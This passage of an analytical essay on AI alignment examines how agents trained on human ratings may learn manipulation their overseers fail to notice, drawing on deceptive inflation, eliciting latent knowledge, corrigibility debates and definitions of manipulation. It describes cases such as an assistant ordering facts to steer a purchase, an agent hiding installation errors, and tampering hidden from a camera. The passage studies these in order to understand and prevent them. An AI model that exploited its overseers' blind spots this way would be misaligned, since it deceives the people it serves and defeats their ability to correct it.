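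Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best agent, the trained agent looks better to the rater, and she overestimates it by more on average. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so it covers the robot hand as well as a scheming assistant. They call a second fault overjustification, in which the rater underestimates the agent less but the agent does worse overall. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan next week's. In one simulation with a very suspicious rater, the agent attempted an installation that it should have skipped, because a silent log would have looked like a cover-up. They prove that if standard training yields an agent that is best according to the ratings but not in fact, that agent must have at least one of these faults.

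The proof assumes that the rater's values are fixed and that what she sees depends only on what happened. The Birch report is harder for her to assess than a log with a missing line, because the assistant wrote it for her with her reactions in mind. The model doesn't cover the story of the idle factory, because that story changes what she values.

Part of the problem comes from assuming that the rater sees everything, and developers could drop that assumption. If they knew what she believes when she sees each log, they could look for values that, combined with those beliefs, explain her choices. In the supplier case, they would work out what the overseer notices separately from what she objects to. They would then treat a missed manipulation as a lapse of attention, not as approval, and the 20 cases would no longer be evidence against the manipulation rule.

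Whether this works depends on how much the learner can infer from the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs leaves some values undetermined, namely any differences that average out to zero under every belief she forms. In an example about installing another package, NumPy, there are no such differences, so her choices determine everything that matters. The CUDA example has them because a successful installation looks the same to her with or without the error-hiding command, so the learner can infer only an average of the two values from her ratings. It could wrongly conclude that she greatly prefers success with errors hidden, and no comparison she made would contradict that.

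They tested the method in four simulated settings with artificial raters. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three settings, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because, according to their theory, the ratings in that setting did not determine the answer. When the ratings do determine it, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In practice, developers would still have to find out what each rater believes, and people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

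The supplier case has the same weakness as the CUDA example. If the learner assumes that the overseer feels the same way about all manipulation, it can infer from the 80 cases she caught how she feels about the 20 she missed. But if it considers that she might mind only the kind she notices, her ratings can't rule that out, because she has never knowingly rated the other kind.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

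An overseer who could find out what the agent knows would have fewer blind spots for the agent to learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of extracting that knowledge from a trained system.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, people judge whether the forecast looks good, and the system carries out the sequences they like. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look just as good. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the information exists inside the system even though the judges don't have it.

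The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The report describes two reporters this training could produce. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Both answer correctly when people can see what is going on. When tampering fools people, the direct translator reveals it, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

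These are the two rules again, applied to answering questions. Christiano and colleagues note that if the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. They set labelling errors aside for most of the report because they think these are easier to deal with than the learner's bias. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, train an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples that most affect what the reporter learns. The tolerable error rate depends on how many examples the reporter needs. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do, but a reporter that needed a billion might need an error rate near one in a billion. By comparison, the overseer in the invented example misses one manipulation in every 50 actions.

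For most of the report, the researchers therefore assume perfect labels and ask whether any training method would reliably produce the direct translator. They propose a method, look for a conceivable case in which it fails, and revise it. For example, they suggest that someone operate the vault while trying to fool other people, then label the results herself, since she knows what she did. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would pass the test and still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands. If AI assistants taught people that physics, the same problem would recur with whatever the assistants couldn't explain.

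The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for proposed solutions, describes another idea. Developers would take pairs of imagined situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other, and reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. A human simulator gives the same answers for both. But a reporter that gives different answers isn't necessarily honest, because its answers could depend on some difference other than the theft.

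Asked by readers how the argument in *Corrigibility* led him to this problem, Christiano replied in a comment about a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner can admit it, clear away the pieces without saying anything, make a feeble attempt to hide the damage, or buy a matching vase and tell an elaborate set of lies. The owner rates each of the first three options lower than the one before. She would like the fourth least if she understood it, but she rates it highest because she notices nothing. Christiano thinks the lower ratings between honesty and successful deception make corrigible behaviour a distinct category, but he doubts that they can be relied on to keep a system honest during training. He guesses that researchers usually do better to work on eliciting latent knowledge, where the main difficulties are probably similar and the goal is clearer.

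The dip exists only if small deceptions are easier to detect than large ones. That is plausible for the vase, but in the Birch report the smaller manipulations are harder to detect. The overseer is less likely to notice a slight change of order than a price put in a footnote. An agent that learned by small steps could move from an even-handed report to a manipulative one without getting a bad rating.

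In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards clearly understanding why it was hard. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved.

Even a solution would cover only part of unnoticed manipulation. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave out questions about what an AI is trying to do. A truthful reporter could tell the purchasing overseer that Alder is cheaper, but she already knows that from the report. She needs to know that she would have chosen Alder if the same facts had come in a different order. The researchers are unsure whether their methods could answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and they say their approaches probably couldn't detect subtle manipulation.

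They suggest dealing with manipulation separately, arguing that it succeeds only because somebody has selected an unusual input. In their example, a man watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later he devotes himself to making paperclips. He can't find anything wrong with his reasoning. But beforehand he would not have cared whether he saw this advertisement or one of many others, and after almost any of the others he would have thought making paperclips was a bad idea. His verdict is suspect because it depends so heavily on a choice he didn't care about. Likewise, if the overseer would pick Alder after reading the facts in most of the orders that seem equally reasonable to her, her choice of Birch is suspect even if nobody can say how the order affected her.

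The idea is tentative, and the researchers give a case where it fails. People reason well in ordinary air but might slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures of gases, so averaging over all the mixtures would make sanity look abnormal.

### Which rule is easier to learn

A natural reply is that the manipulation rule is simpler. The noticing rule appears to be the manipulation rule plus a condition, and stating that condition requires describing what the overseer reads closely, what she skims and what she knows about persuasion. If that description takes thousands of bits, the learner might do better to use the manipulation rule and accept 20 wrong predictions.

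This is right about the rules as worded, but a learner could make the noticing rule's predictions without using the concept of manipulation, just by predicting what rating she will write down. An agent that works closely with her has to predict her behaviour anyway. Christiano points out in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that an AI can reuse its existing ability to predict people to give them the answers they will reward, whereas it may have to build something new to translate its own knowledge into language. For such an agent, the noticing rule could be the shorter one.

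Christiano and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming any reuse. They consider penalising reporters for complexity, in the hope that simulating a whole person is more complex than translating a few concepts. But the human simulator's complexity depends only on how complicated people are, whereas the direct translator's grows with the difference between human concepts and the predictor's. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even the number of people in a room becomes a complicated function of its internal state. If its concepts are different enough from ours, simulating a person is simpler. A preference for simplicity therefore can't guarantee honesty. Honesty may still be the simpler option in systems that people actually build, and the researchers allow that existing models may use mostly human concepts.

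The proponents can also appeal to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text before anyone rates its behaviour. That text contains many accounts of people who were manipulated without realising it, found out later and were furious. A model trained on it may already have a concept of manipulation that covers unnoticed cases. The ratings would then only have to pick out that concept, which might take very little information. Many of the machine learning researchers Christiano has talked to are optimistic for a related reason. They expect developers to find some way to get sufficiently intelligent models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the measure that trains them. He adds that many alignment researchers are very sceptical.

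Pretraining weakens the objection because it gives the agent information beyond the overseer's ratings about what she minds. But the same text also describes many magicians, fraudsters and advertisers who knew what their audiences would miss, so it makes the noticing rule easier to learn too. Pretraining also doesn't change the 20 labels. If training continues on ratings that reward unnoticed manipulation, the accumulated penalty for wrong predictions will eventually outweigh any fixed head start. The reply is therefore most convincing when the ratings are few or accurate, and least convincing when developers train heavily on the judgments of someone the agent regularly fools.

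### What a more capable agent predicts

Christiano finds it reassuring that a more intelligent agent is better at predicting its overseer's disapproval. But in the invented example, greater intelligence also strengthens the case for the noticing rule.

All 20 errors fall among the 100 manipulative actions, but the figure of 141 bits allows for them to fall anywhere among the 1,000 ratings. A learner that knew this, but couldn't yet predict which manipulations the overseer would miss, could correct its predictions with $100\,H(0.2) \approx 72$ bits. Adopting the noticing rule wouldn't help it without that ability, so it would do best to conclude that she objects to manipulation and is sometimes careless.

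Now suppose the learner improves enough to sort the 100 manipulations into 50 crude ones, of which she misses 2, and 50 subtle ones, of which she misses 18. The corrections now cost

$$50\,H(0.04) + 50\,H(0.36) \approx 59 \text{ bits},$$

a saving of 13. A learner that could predict her attention perfectly would save all 72. The reward for modelling her blind spots therefore grows with the learner's ability to do so, and a weak learner might settle on the manipulation rule merely because it couldn't follow the other one.

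This makes early evidence less reassuring than Christiano suggests. A system might avoid manipulation in early tests because it can't tell which manipulations its overseer would miss. A more capable successor trained on the same kind of ratings could identify them.

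## The argument that the overseer may not know manipulation from education

The second objection is that some kinds of influence are neither clearly manipulation nor clearly education, and the person being influenced often can't say which they are. Suppose developers recovered the missing labels, so that all 1,000 ratings recorded the overseer's informed approval. The purchasing assistant would then learn not to write the Birch report. But it still might not learn what to do about the story of the idle factory, because the overseer might have no settled opinion about it even after hearing everything.

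### The valet and the charity

Armstrong's valet example in *The limits of corrigibility* starts with an easy case. Armstrong calls it clearly manipulative for the valet to select photographs that favour one grandnephew. A better valet would bring a representative cross-section of the photographs. An even better one would ask what the billionaire wants to base his will on and choose representative photographs relevant to that.

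In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him, select for flattery without asking, or take him at his word. If the billionaire would admit it only after a very manipulative conversation, the valet would have to manipulate him to get him to say what he really wants.

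In another variation, the billionaire is going senile and wants to write the will he would have written in his prime. He underestimates his decline and is badly wrong about what he used to be like. The valet could try to leave control with the man as he is, the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be, and each might write a different will. An instruction to keep the billionaire in control doesn't specify which of them the valet should serve.

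In these versions, the billionaire has, or once had, preferences about his family that the valet can consult. In Armstrong's next version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what a good charity is, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. He could instead emphasise administrative costs, or appeal to the billionaire's emotions or to his loyalty to people like himself. All of these approaches broadly fit the billionaire's present values and his ideas about how those values should develop. Each could make him a different kind of donor, and he might be quite content with what he had learned.

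Asking the billionaire in advance, which disposes of the Birch report, achieves much less here. Suppose he hears the plans for three honest courses, one built around cost-effectiveness, one around administrative costs and one around local need. They all sound sensible, and he rates each of them 7 out of 10:

$$R_{\text{now}}(c_1) = R_{\text{now}}(c_2) = R_{\text{now}}(c_3) = 7.$$

If the billionaire approves equally of several courses, some habit left over from the agent's training will determine which one he gets, and that may decide where his fortune goes. In another online discussion in 2018, one participant argued for this reason that approval leaves a great many variables unconstrained. Another replied that an instruction to take the action with the highest expected score leaves nothing open. That is true whenever the scores differ, but even a lead of a hundredth of a point would then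 decide the course, and it would be odd to say that the billionaire had chosen his own education that way.

### Defining manipulation by its methods or by its outcome

Armstrong sees two ways to define manipulation and thinks both fail. Developers could define it by its methods, such as tricking people, threatening them, abusing them emotionally or feeding them slanted information. He finds it very plausible that an agent could learn from examples to avoid these methods. But his pleasant hour of persuasion requires none of them, so an agent that avoided them could still get the same result. An honest course on administrative costs uses none of them either.

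The alternative is to define manipulation by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up doing, believing or valuing with an ideal outcome. This would catch the pleasant conversation. But to know the ideal outcome, the agent would have to work out what the person truly values, and Armstrong asks why an agent that had done this shouldn't just pursue those values. If $R$ stands for everything the billionaire truly values, being corrigible seems to reduce to respecting $R$ and not leading him away from it. Armstrong concludes that strong, long-term corrigibility is part of the problem of learning human values, although its appeal had been that an agent could be safe before anyone solved that problem.

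Armstrong considers some shortcuts in *The limits of corrigibility*. The agent could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. It could also work out that a person should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing the contents, because it needs to know only how that person's values depend on the evidence. Designers could also forbid certain methods and keep the range wide enough to leave people some choice. Armstrong thinks the agent would still have to do almost all the work of establishing human values.

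The dilemma is much less serious for everyday requests, and Armstrong exempts a few simple examples from it. The purchasing overseer has stated her priorities and the contract lasts a year, so the assistant does not need a theory of her deepest values to tell that steering her to Birch leaves her worse off. The dilemma is serious when an agent's influence is large and lasting, or when the person has asked for help deciding what to value.

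Christiano, in the comments, declined to choose between methods and outcomes. He proposed asking what the AI is trying to achieve, which is the basis of his questioning test, or how "some idealized deliberative process" would judge its actions. The second proposal applies an ideal to the act, whereas Armstrong applies one to the result. That can make the problem easier, because a careful judge can condemn the stacked photographs without knowing which grandnephew deserves the money. She can also condemn a course on charities that conceals every criterion but one. But to choose among several open and honest courses, she needs a view about how people ought to form their values, and equally careful judges may disagree about that. Armstrong replied that Christiano's account didn't help much when the AI has to determine a person's preferences, and he gave the charity case as an example.

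### Ulterior motives

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Armstrong had assumed that any useful safety property must concern outcomes. In his comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, he described corrigibility as wanting to help people and being capable enough to do it properly. For example, the AI has to know that helping people includes helping them understand its true reasoning, and that it could be wrong about what they value. He thought basically any of Armstrong's ways of teaching the billionaire would be corrigible if the AI had no ulterior motive.

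He gave the example of an AI that persuades the billionaire to concentrate on administrative costs. The AI is incorrigible if it does this because charities would then be easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does this because it has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal. The billionaire might hear the same words in both cases.

This test gives the right answer for the Birch report, since the assistant was seeking looser delivery targets. The idle factory case is less clear. The assistant may have no ulterior motive for telling that story, and the test would then excuse it. But Christiano objected to being influenced without his knowledge, and he made no exception for good intentions.

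Shah partly closed this gap by adding that, ideally, the AI would mention every way it sees of convincing the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. The purchasing assistant could tell the overseer that it thinks she gives price too much weight, and offer her the story, some figures on late deliveries, or no further argument. She may well have a preference, and she can refuse. But the billionaire may know as little about how he wants to be persuaded as about what makes a good charity, and the way the AI describes the options could sway his answer.

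Shah acknowledged that nobody had a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motives, though he thought the problem looked tractable. Even a perfect test of motive would not detect the cases where the AI means well but the person still comes to believe or value something he shouldn't.

### A religious conversion and an honest mistake

A participant in the other 2018 discussion described a user who asks his AI to help him survive. Among other things, the AI converts him to a religion, because belonging to a church will give him a support group and improve his chances. The overseer, who judges the AI's conduct on the user's behalf, allows the conversion because she regards religious teaching as education, or because she wrongly believes that the user does. The participant argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education or helpful information,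 so overseers have to rely on their own opinions or their idea of the user's opinions. If they judge wrongly, the AI will manipulate a user it is trying to help.

Someone else answered that if a person asks for education and is harmed by it, the AI's corrigibility isn't at fault, and that an AI that refused to teach him would be more worrying. But the user in the example had asked only to survive. The respondent compared the case to an AI disconnecting its own shutdown button, which is acceptable if the user requested it but not if he asked only to be kept safe. By that comparison, the conversion also looks like a failure. The respondent wasn't sure, though, that the comparison applied to a person's thinking as it does to a physical control, and allowed that the concept might be "fundamentally ill-defined".

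The example is probably too easy to show that the concept is ill-defined. If asked beforehand whether an AI should convert them so that they would have company, most people would have a firm answer. The AI could predict that answer, so its mistake was to rely on an overseer who had misjudged the user. In a milder but harder case, the AI might suggest a church choir to a lonely user, expecting that faith might follow and thinking that this would do him good. Many users wouldn't know, before or afterwards, whether the AI should do that.

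Wei Dai, in a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, gave an example that involves no concealment. An AI tells its user that he doesn't currently value X but that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably should. It adds that this will soon be relevant and offers to schedule time to go through the most important arguments on both sides. All of this is true, but the AI's understanding of moral philosophy is biased, giving some types of argument too much weight and others too little. The AI also works hard to make its arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get an honest answer to each, detect nothing wrong, and end up convinced of a wrong X. Dai noted that X could also be a factual belief or a strategy.

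Christiano's questioning test can't reveal anything here, since the AI has already said what it is doing. The AI also has no ulterior motive. Informed approval doesn't reveal the bias either, because it adds only what the agent knows, and the agent doesn't know that it is biased. The honest assistant's behavior is therefore not unnoticed manipulation as defined here, and it may not be manipulation at all.

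Christiano treated the overseer's failure to tell manipulation from education as moral error. He replied that people who have to answer a moral question in the short term may get it wrong, whether they deliberate alone or with an AI's help. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and was not hoping for one that would eliminate the possibility of moral error. He argued that such an AI could also follow this reasoning, and would be as careful as its users about irreversible commitments and changes in their values.

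Dai objected that he wanted an AI as competent in philosophy and morality as in science, technology and persuasion, not an infallible one. Preferably it would be more competent in philosophy and morality, to leave a margin of safety. His example is alarming because of the imbalance between these skills. A friend with odd moral views who argues badly is mostly harmless, but an expert persuader could spread the same views widely. Dai also doubted that caution about values would work out well if other fields were advancing very fast.

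### Whether the agent can move its own standard

When the honest assistant convinces its user of X, it may also change how the user judges the assistant. Dai took up Armstrong's question of which billionaire the valet should serve and asked whether an AI should be corrigible to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. The answer affects Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a basin of attraction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano comparing his systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who are in much less danger from a misstep than someone crossing a balance beam.

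Dai argued that if the AI answers to the original user, it has no such protection, because the person now available to correct it believes X and nothing pushes the AI back towards what he used to believe. If it answers to the current user, the basin may exist, but it is "a moving target which can be pushed around by the AI".

Christiano chose the current user, agreeing that this was the only way to have a basin. He also accepted that the user, the AI or anything else in the world could move it. He wanted an AI that changes the user's values in the way the user wants, so that people are no worse off than they would be with normal reflection. Dai answered that small errors in the AI's understanding of how the user wants to change could compound, and that if the user has only a vague idea of how he wants to change, the AI's own tendencies will largely determine how he does.

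A toy model gives some idea of the sizes involved. Put the user's values on a single scale, and let $d_n$ be the distance, after $n$ conversations, between his values and where normal reflection would have taken them. Each conversation moves him by a small error $\delta$. If nothing brings him back, then

$$d_n = n\delta \;\text{ when every error points the same way,} \qquad d_n \approx \sqrt{n}\,\delta \;\text{ when directions are random.}$$

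After 1,000 conversations the distance is $1000\delta$ in the first case and typically about $32\delta$ in the second. The AI might know the user's current values perfectly throughout, so an AI well inside Christiano's basin could still move those values a long way.

Armstrong was working on techniques for a weaker kind of corrigibility, such as making an AI indifferent to certain effects on people. He wrote in *The limits of corrigibility* that at best these could turn the AI's manipulation into a random walk. In the model that would be a big improvement, from $1000\delta$ to $32\delta$. The techniques wouldn't do much about Dai's honest assistant, which isn't trying to push its user anywhere but pushes him the same way every time because its bias is consistent.

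The model overstates the danger if people tend to recover. If the user's own reflection undoes a fraction $k$ of his accumulated drift between conversations, a consistent push can't take him further than $\delta/k$. With $k$ at 5%, the limit is $20\delta$, however many conversations he has. The severity of Dai's problem therefore depends heavily on how well human reflection corrects itself. A participant in the other 2018 discussion called this a crux. He doubted that reflection is so robust. He thought a person following suggestions she would enthusiastically endorse one by one could arrive at a vast range of outcomes, most of them undesirable. He offered this as an intuition, and nobody in the exchange had measurements to counter it.

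Christiano also questioned whether AI's influence would be unusual. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values in ways they didn't endorse, and by more than AI will. He added that an aligned AI would at least try, perhaps imperfectly, to minimise its effect. Dai expected superintelligent AIs to mediate all or most interactions between people, which would give them far more influence than any earlier communications technology had.

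### How much of the dispute is about words

Dai and Christiano ended up agreeing on more than their examples suggest. Dai listed three open questions: how to protect people's values against drift caused by AI, what an AI should do when its user has little idea how he wants to change, and how to make AI competent at helping with moral questions. He suggested that these were separate from how to make an AI corrigible. Christiano agreed and said he considered them significantly less urgent. Whether the honest assistant manipulates its user or leads him into moral error thus depends largely on how "manipulation" is defined. The participant who proposed the religious conversion also thought that whether to call it a failure of corrigibility was a question of terminology.

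Other parts of the disagreement would remain whatever words were used. The proponents' argument requires that the overseer would object to what the agent is considering. The billionaire wouldn't object to any of the three honest courses, so the argument gives an approval-directed agent no reason to prefer one of them, even if its learned standard predicts informed approval perfectly. Developers could tell it to present all three, but it would still have to choose their order and how much time to give each.

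Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how large these problems are, which is partly an empirical question. Christiano himself worried that AI might be better, relative to humans, at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it, and he thought moral and philosophical competence was related to that problem. Persuasion seems to have rapid feedback, since a listener's agreement is quick to observe, whereas a mistake in a moral argument may take generations to find. If so, ordinary progress in AI would tend to produce the imbalance in Dai's example.

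Dai later took a bleaker view in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, writing that defending against AI-powered persuasion and manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed. He thought this could take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Metaphilosophy may be needed in the case of the honest assistant, whose user would need some way to tell a good moral argument from one that is merely convincing. The cases of the stacked photographs and the Birch report are much easier, because the billionaire and the purchasing overseer would know what they thought of those as soon as somebody explained them.

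## Definitions of manipulation and whether an agent could apply them

Armstrong considers defining manipulation by its methods or by its outcome, which leaves out the influencer's aim and how much the influencer cares whether the other person reasons well. Philosophers have based definitions on each of these, and also on whether the influence is hidden and how it affects a person's reasoning. An agent can use such a definition to reject its own plans only if it can tell whether the definition applies, and an overseer who uses one to mark those plans down must be able to tell this herself.

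The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with the example of Irving, who has tried and failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Each of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but they have so little in common that most definitions leave some of them out. Scholars also disagree about which definition is the leading one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the European Union's AI law, treats hidden influence as the leading definition, while *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats trickery as the leading one.

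### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, and a patient may have no idea that the wording affected her. The Birch report works in much the same way.

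The best counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants and how she is trying to get it. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator hides his intention even when the influence itself is obvious. Iago does hide his intention from Othello, who takes him for a friend, but the teenager doesn't hide hers.

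AI research has nevertheless adopted the idea of a hidden intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for warning users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective hidden from her. The Birch report fits this definition well. The overseer expects the report to influence her, since she asked for it, but she doesn't know that the assistant's objective is easier delivery targets.

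Nagging matters little for unnoticed manipulation, because an overseer notices being nagged and can give a low rating. A greater difficulty is that much hidden influence is innocent. Any comparison of two suppliers has to put one first, which may give that supplier an advantage the reader doesn't notice. A definition that counted all hidden influence as manipulation would rule out almost any report the assistant could write.

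Defenders of "nudges", which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented that lead people to choose better, sometimes argue from this that choosing an order deliberately can't be manipulative either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse Jones if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Likewise, an assistant that puts Birch first to steer the overseer isn't excused because some supplier must come first. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) quotes a fuller version of Susser's definition, on which the manipulator acts intentionally and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This version is more plausible, but applying it requires knowing why the influencer acted.

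### Bypassing reason or subverting it

Other definitions contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Under the strictest, a manipulator changes what someone does without engaging her reasoning at all, as subliminal advertising would if it were effective enough. Hardly anything meets this standard. Tonya still deliberates when Irving makes her feel guilty, and the purchasing overseer deliberates throughout.

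A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. It covers Irving's tactics, but it also covers dressing up for a job interview and graphic smoking warnings that give smokers no new information. Its defenders could accept some appeals to emotion as rational, but they would then have to say which ones, and that is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

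Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. On this view the manipulator needs her to reason, because he gets his result through her reasoning. This describes the Birch report well. The early lead helps Birch only because the overseer goes on to compare the two suppliers, and it would not affect an overseer who chose by tossing a coin.

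Definitions of this sort still have to specify whether the reasons that count are those a person has in her own judgment or those that would in fact serve her. For the Birch report the two coincide, since Alder is the better choice by her stated priorities. They may differ for the idle factory story. If price deserves the weight she used to give it, the story makes her respond to her reasons less well, but if she was neglecting reliability, it makes her respond better.

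### Trickery and carelessness

In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. A belief violates its norm when it is false, an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation, and attention when the person dwells on something that matters less to her choice. In the classic example, Iago gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

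Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether the belief or emotion must actually be faulty or the manipulator must only think it is. Noggle's 1996 version requires only that the manipulator think so, which makes the definition unusually easy for a machine to apply. The assistant can classify the Birch report as trickery without considering whether the overseer will notice, because it thinks Alder is better by her priorities and is trying to leave her thinking otherwise. If it tells the story of the idle factory because it believes she undervalues reliability, the story isn't trickery, because the assistant isn't trying to induce anything it thinks is faulty. Dai's honest assistant, which has a biased view of moral philosophy, isn't using trickery by this definition either. If the fault has to be real, whether these two cases are trickery depends on what the person ought to value.

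Nagging and emotional blackmail are counterexamples again, because neither has to mislead anyone. In 2025 Noggle tried to account for them by arguing that pressure works through akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. On this view, a father who buys his nagging daughter a phone while thinking he shouldn't has made a mistake, much as Othello has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. But a father might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and his daughter would still seem to have manipulated him.

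Michael Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method shows her any reason to do, think or feel what the influencer wants. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. The case that best supports it is an algorithm that tries out many layouts and notifications on a shopping site and keeps whichever increase sales, without taking customers' reasons into account. It may keep some that everybody would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The robot hand that appeared to be grasping an object fits Klenk's definition for the same reason. Covering such cases is an advantage over the trickery definition, since manipulation learned by trial and error is the kind that Christiano's argument handles worst.

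Klenk's definition seems too broad, however, when applied to the job interview. Few applicants ask themselves whether a good suit gives the employer any reason to hire them, and it would be harsh to call them manipulators.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) concludes that no set of conditions will capture the concept of manipulation. In his view, acts are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest cases, in features such as concealment and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. The lack of a definition may be less of a problem for building an AI agent than for philosophy, because neural networks learn many concepts from examples alone. But somebody has to label the examples, and an overseer would mislabel any manipulation she fails to notice.

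### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues consider AI systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. They discuss four criteria and find it difficult to include any of them in a definition of manipulation.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how an agent's decisions, its reward and everything relevant in between affect one another. The agent has an incentive to control the overseer's opinion if a path runs from its action to its reward through that opinion:

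$$\text{report} \to \text{overseer's opinion} \to \text{rating}.$$

The assistant has this incentive whenever the overseer reads its report and then rates it. It may still not act on the incentive, for example because it has had too little training to learn how to.

Carroll and colleagues add *intent* to pick out systems that reliably do act on such incentives. A system intends a behaviour, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. They summarise two attempts to make this precise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option with higher expected utility according to its own model of the world:

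$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(a')] \quad \text{for every available } a'.$$

Ashton bases his definitions of intent on criminal law. In the most basic one, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant that wrote the Birch report meets all four conditions. It could have opened with Alder, it will see which supplier the overseer picks, it expects her to pick Birch, and it gains from the easier targets. An assistant that put Birch first because of its template could also meet them if it foresaw the effect. So this basic definition doesn't distinguish a result the system aims for from a side effect that benefits it.

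A definition of agency by Kenton and coauthors, which Carroll and colleagues also describe, suggests a way to tell the two assistants apart. An agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If the order of a report stopped influencing the overseer, the assistant that was trying to steer her would no longer have a reason to put Birch first, while the assistant following a template would keep the same order.

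*Deception* is narrower than manipulation and requires intent, because a deceiver intends someone to believe what he thinks is false. He can do this with true statements, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. By this definition, the Birch report is probably deceptive even though every sentence in it is true, because the assistant intends the overseer to conclude that Birch suits her better.

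*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. If she knows about the influence, they would call it persuasion when she assents to it and coercion when she doesn't. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people what they noticed, because they may misunderstand the system, and a question about a particular influence can prompt them to say that it occurred. For example, an overseer asked whether the order of the report affected her may say yes only because she was asked.

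Whether a system caused *harm* depends on what would have happened otherwise. Some researchers therefore estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without the system. Her earlier preferences can't serve as the baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, for instance by reading the news. But "without the system" could mean that the purchasing overseer used a different assistant, filled in a spreadsheet or had no help, and someone must still judge which of the resulting preferences are worse. Other researchers avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Their definition includes a program that puts mathematics exercises in the order that best teaches its students.

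*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation without reference to intent. As Carroll and colleagues summarise the definition, the person's response has to benefit the system, and the signs of manipulation are bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions for the person. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this might include harmless cases, such as a story that plays on the emotions. The story of the idle factory fits that description very closely, so the definition gives little help with it.

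### Manipulation that leaves a person no worse off

An AI system could also distort what a person asks for and still give her what she would have wanted. Carey and Everitt (2023) show this in *Human Control* with a chatbot whose user can ask it to stop.

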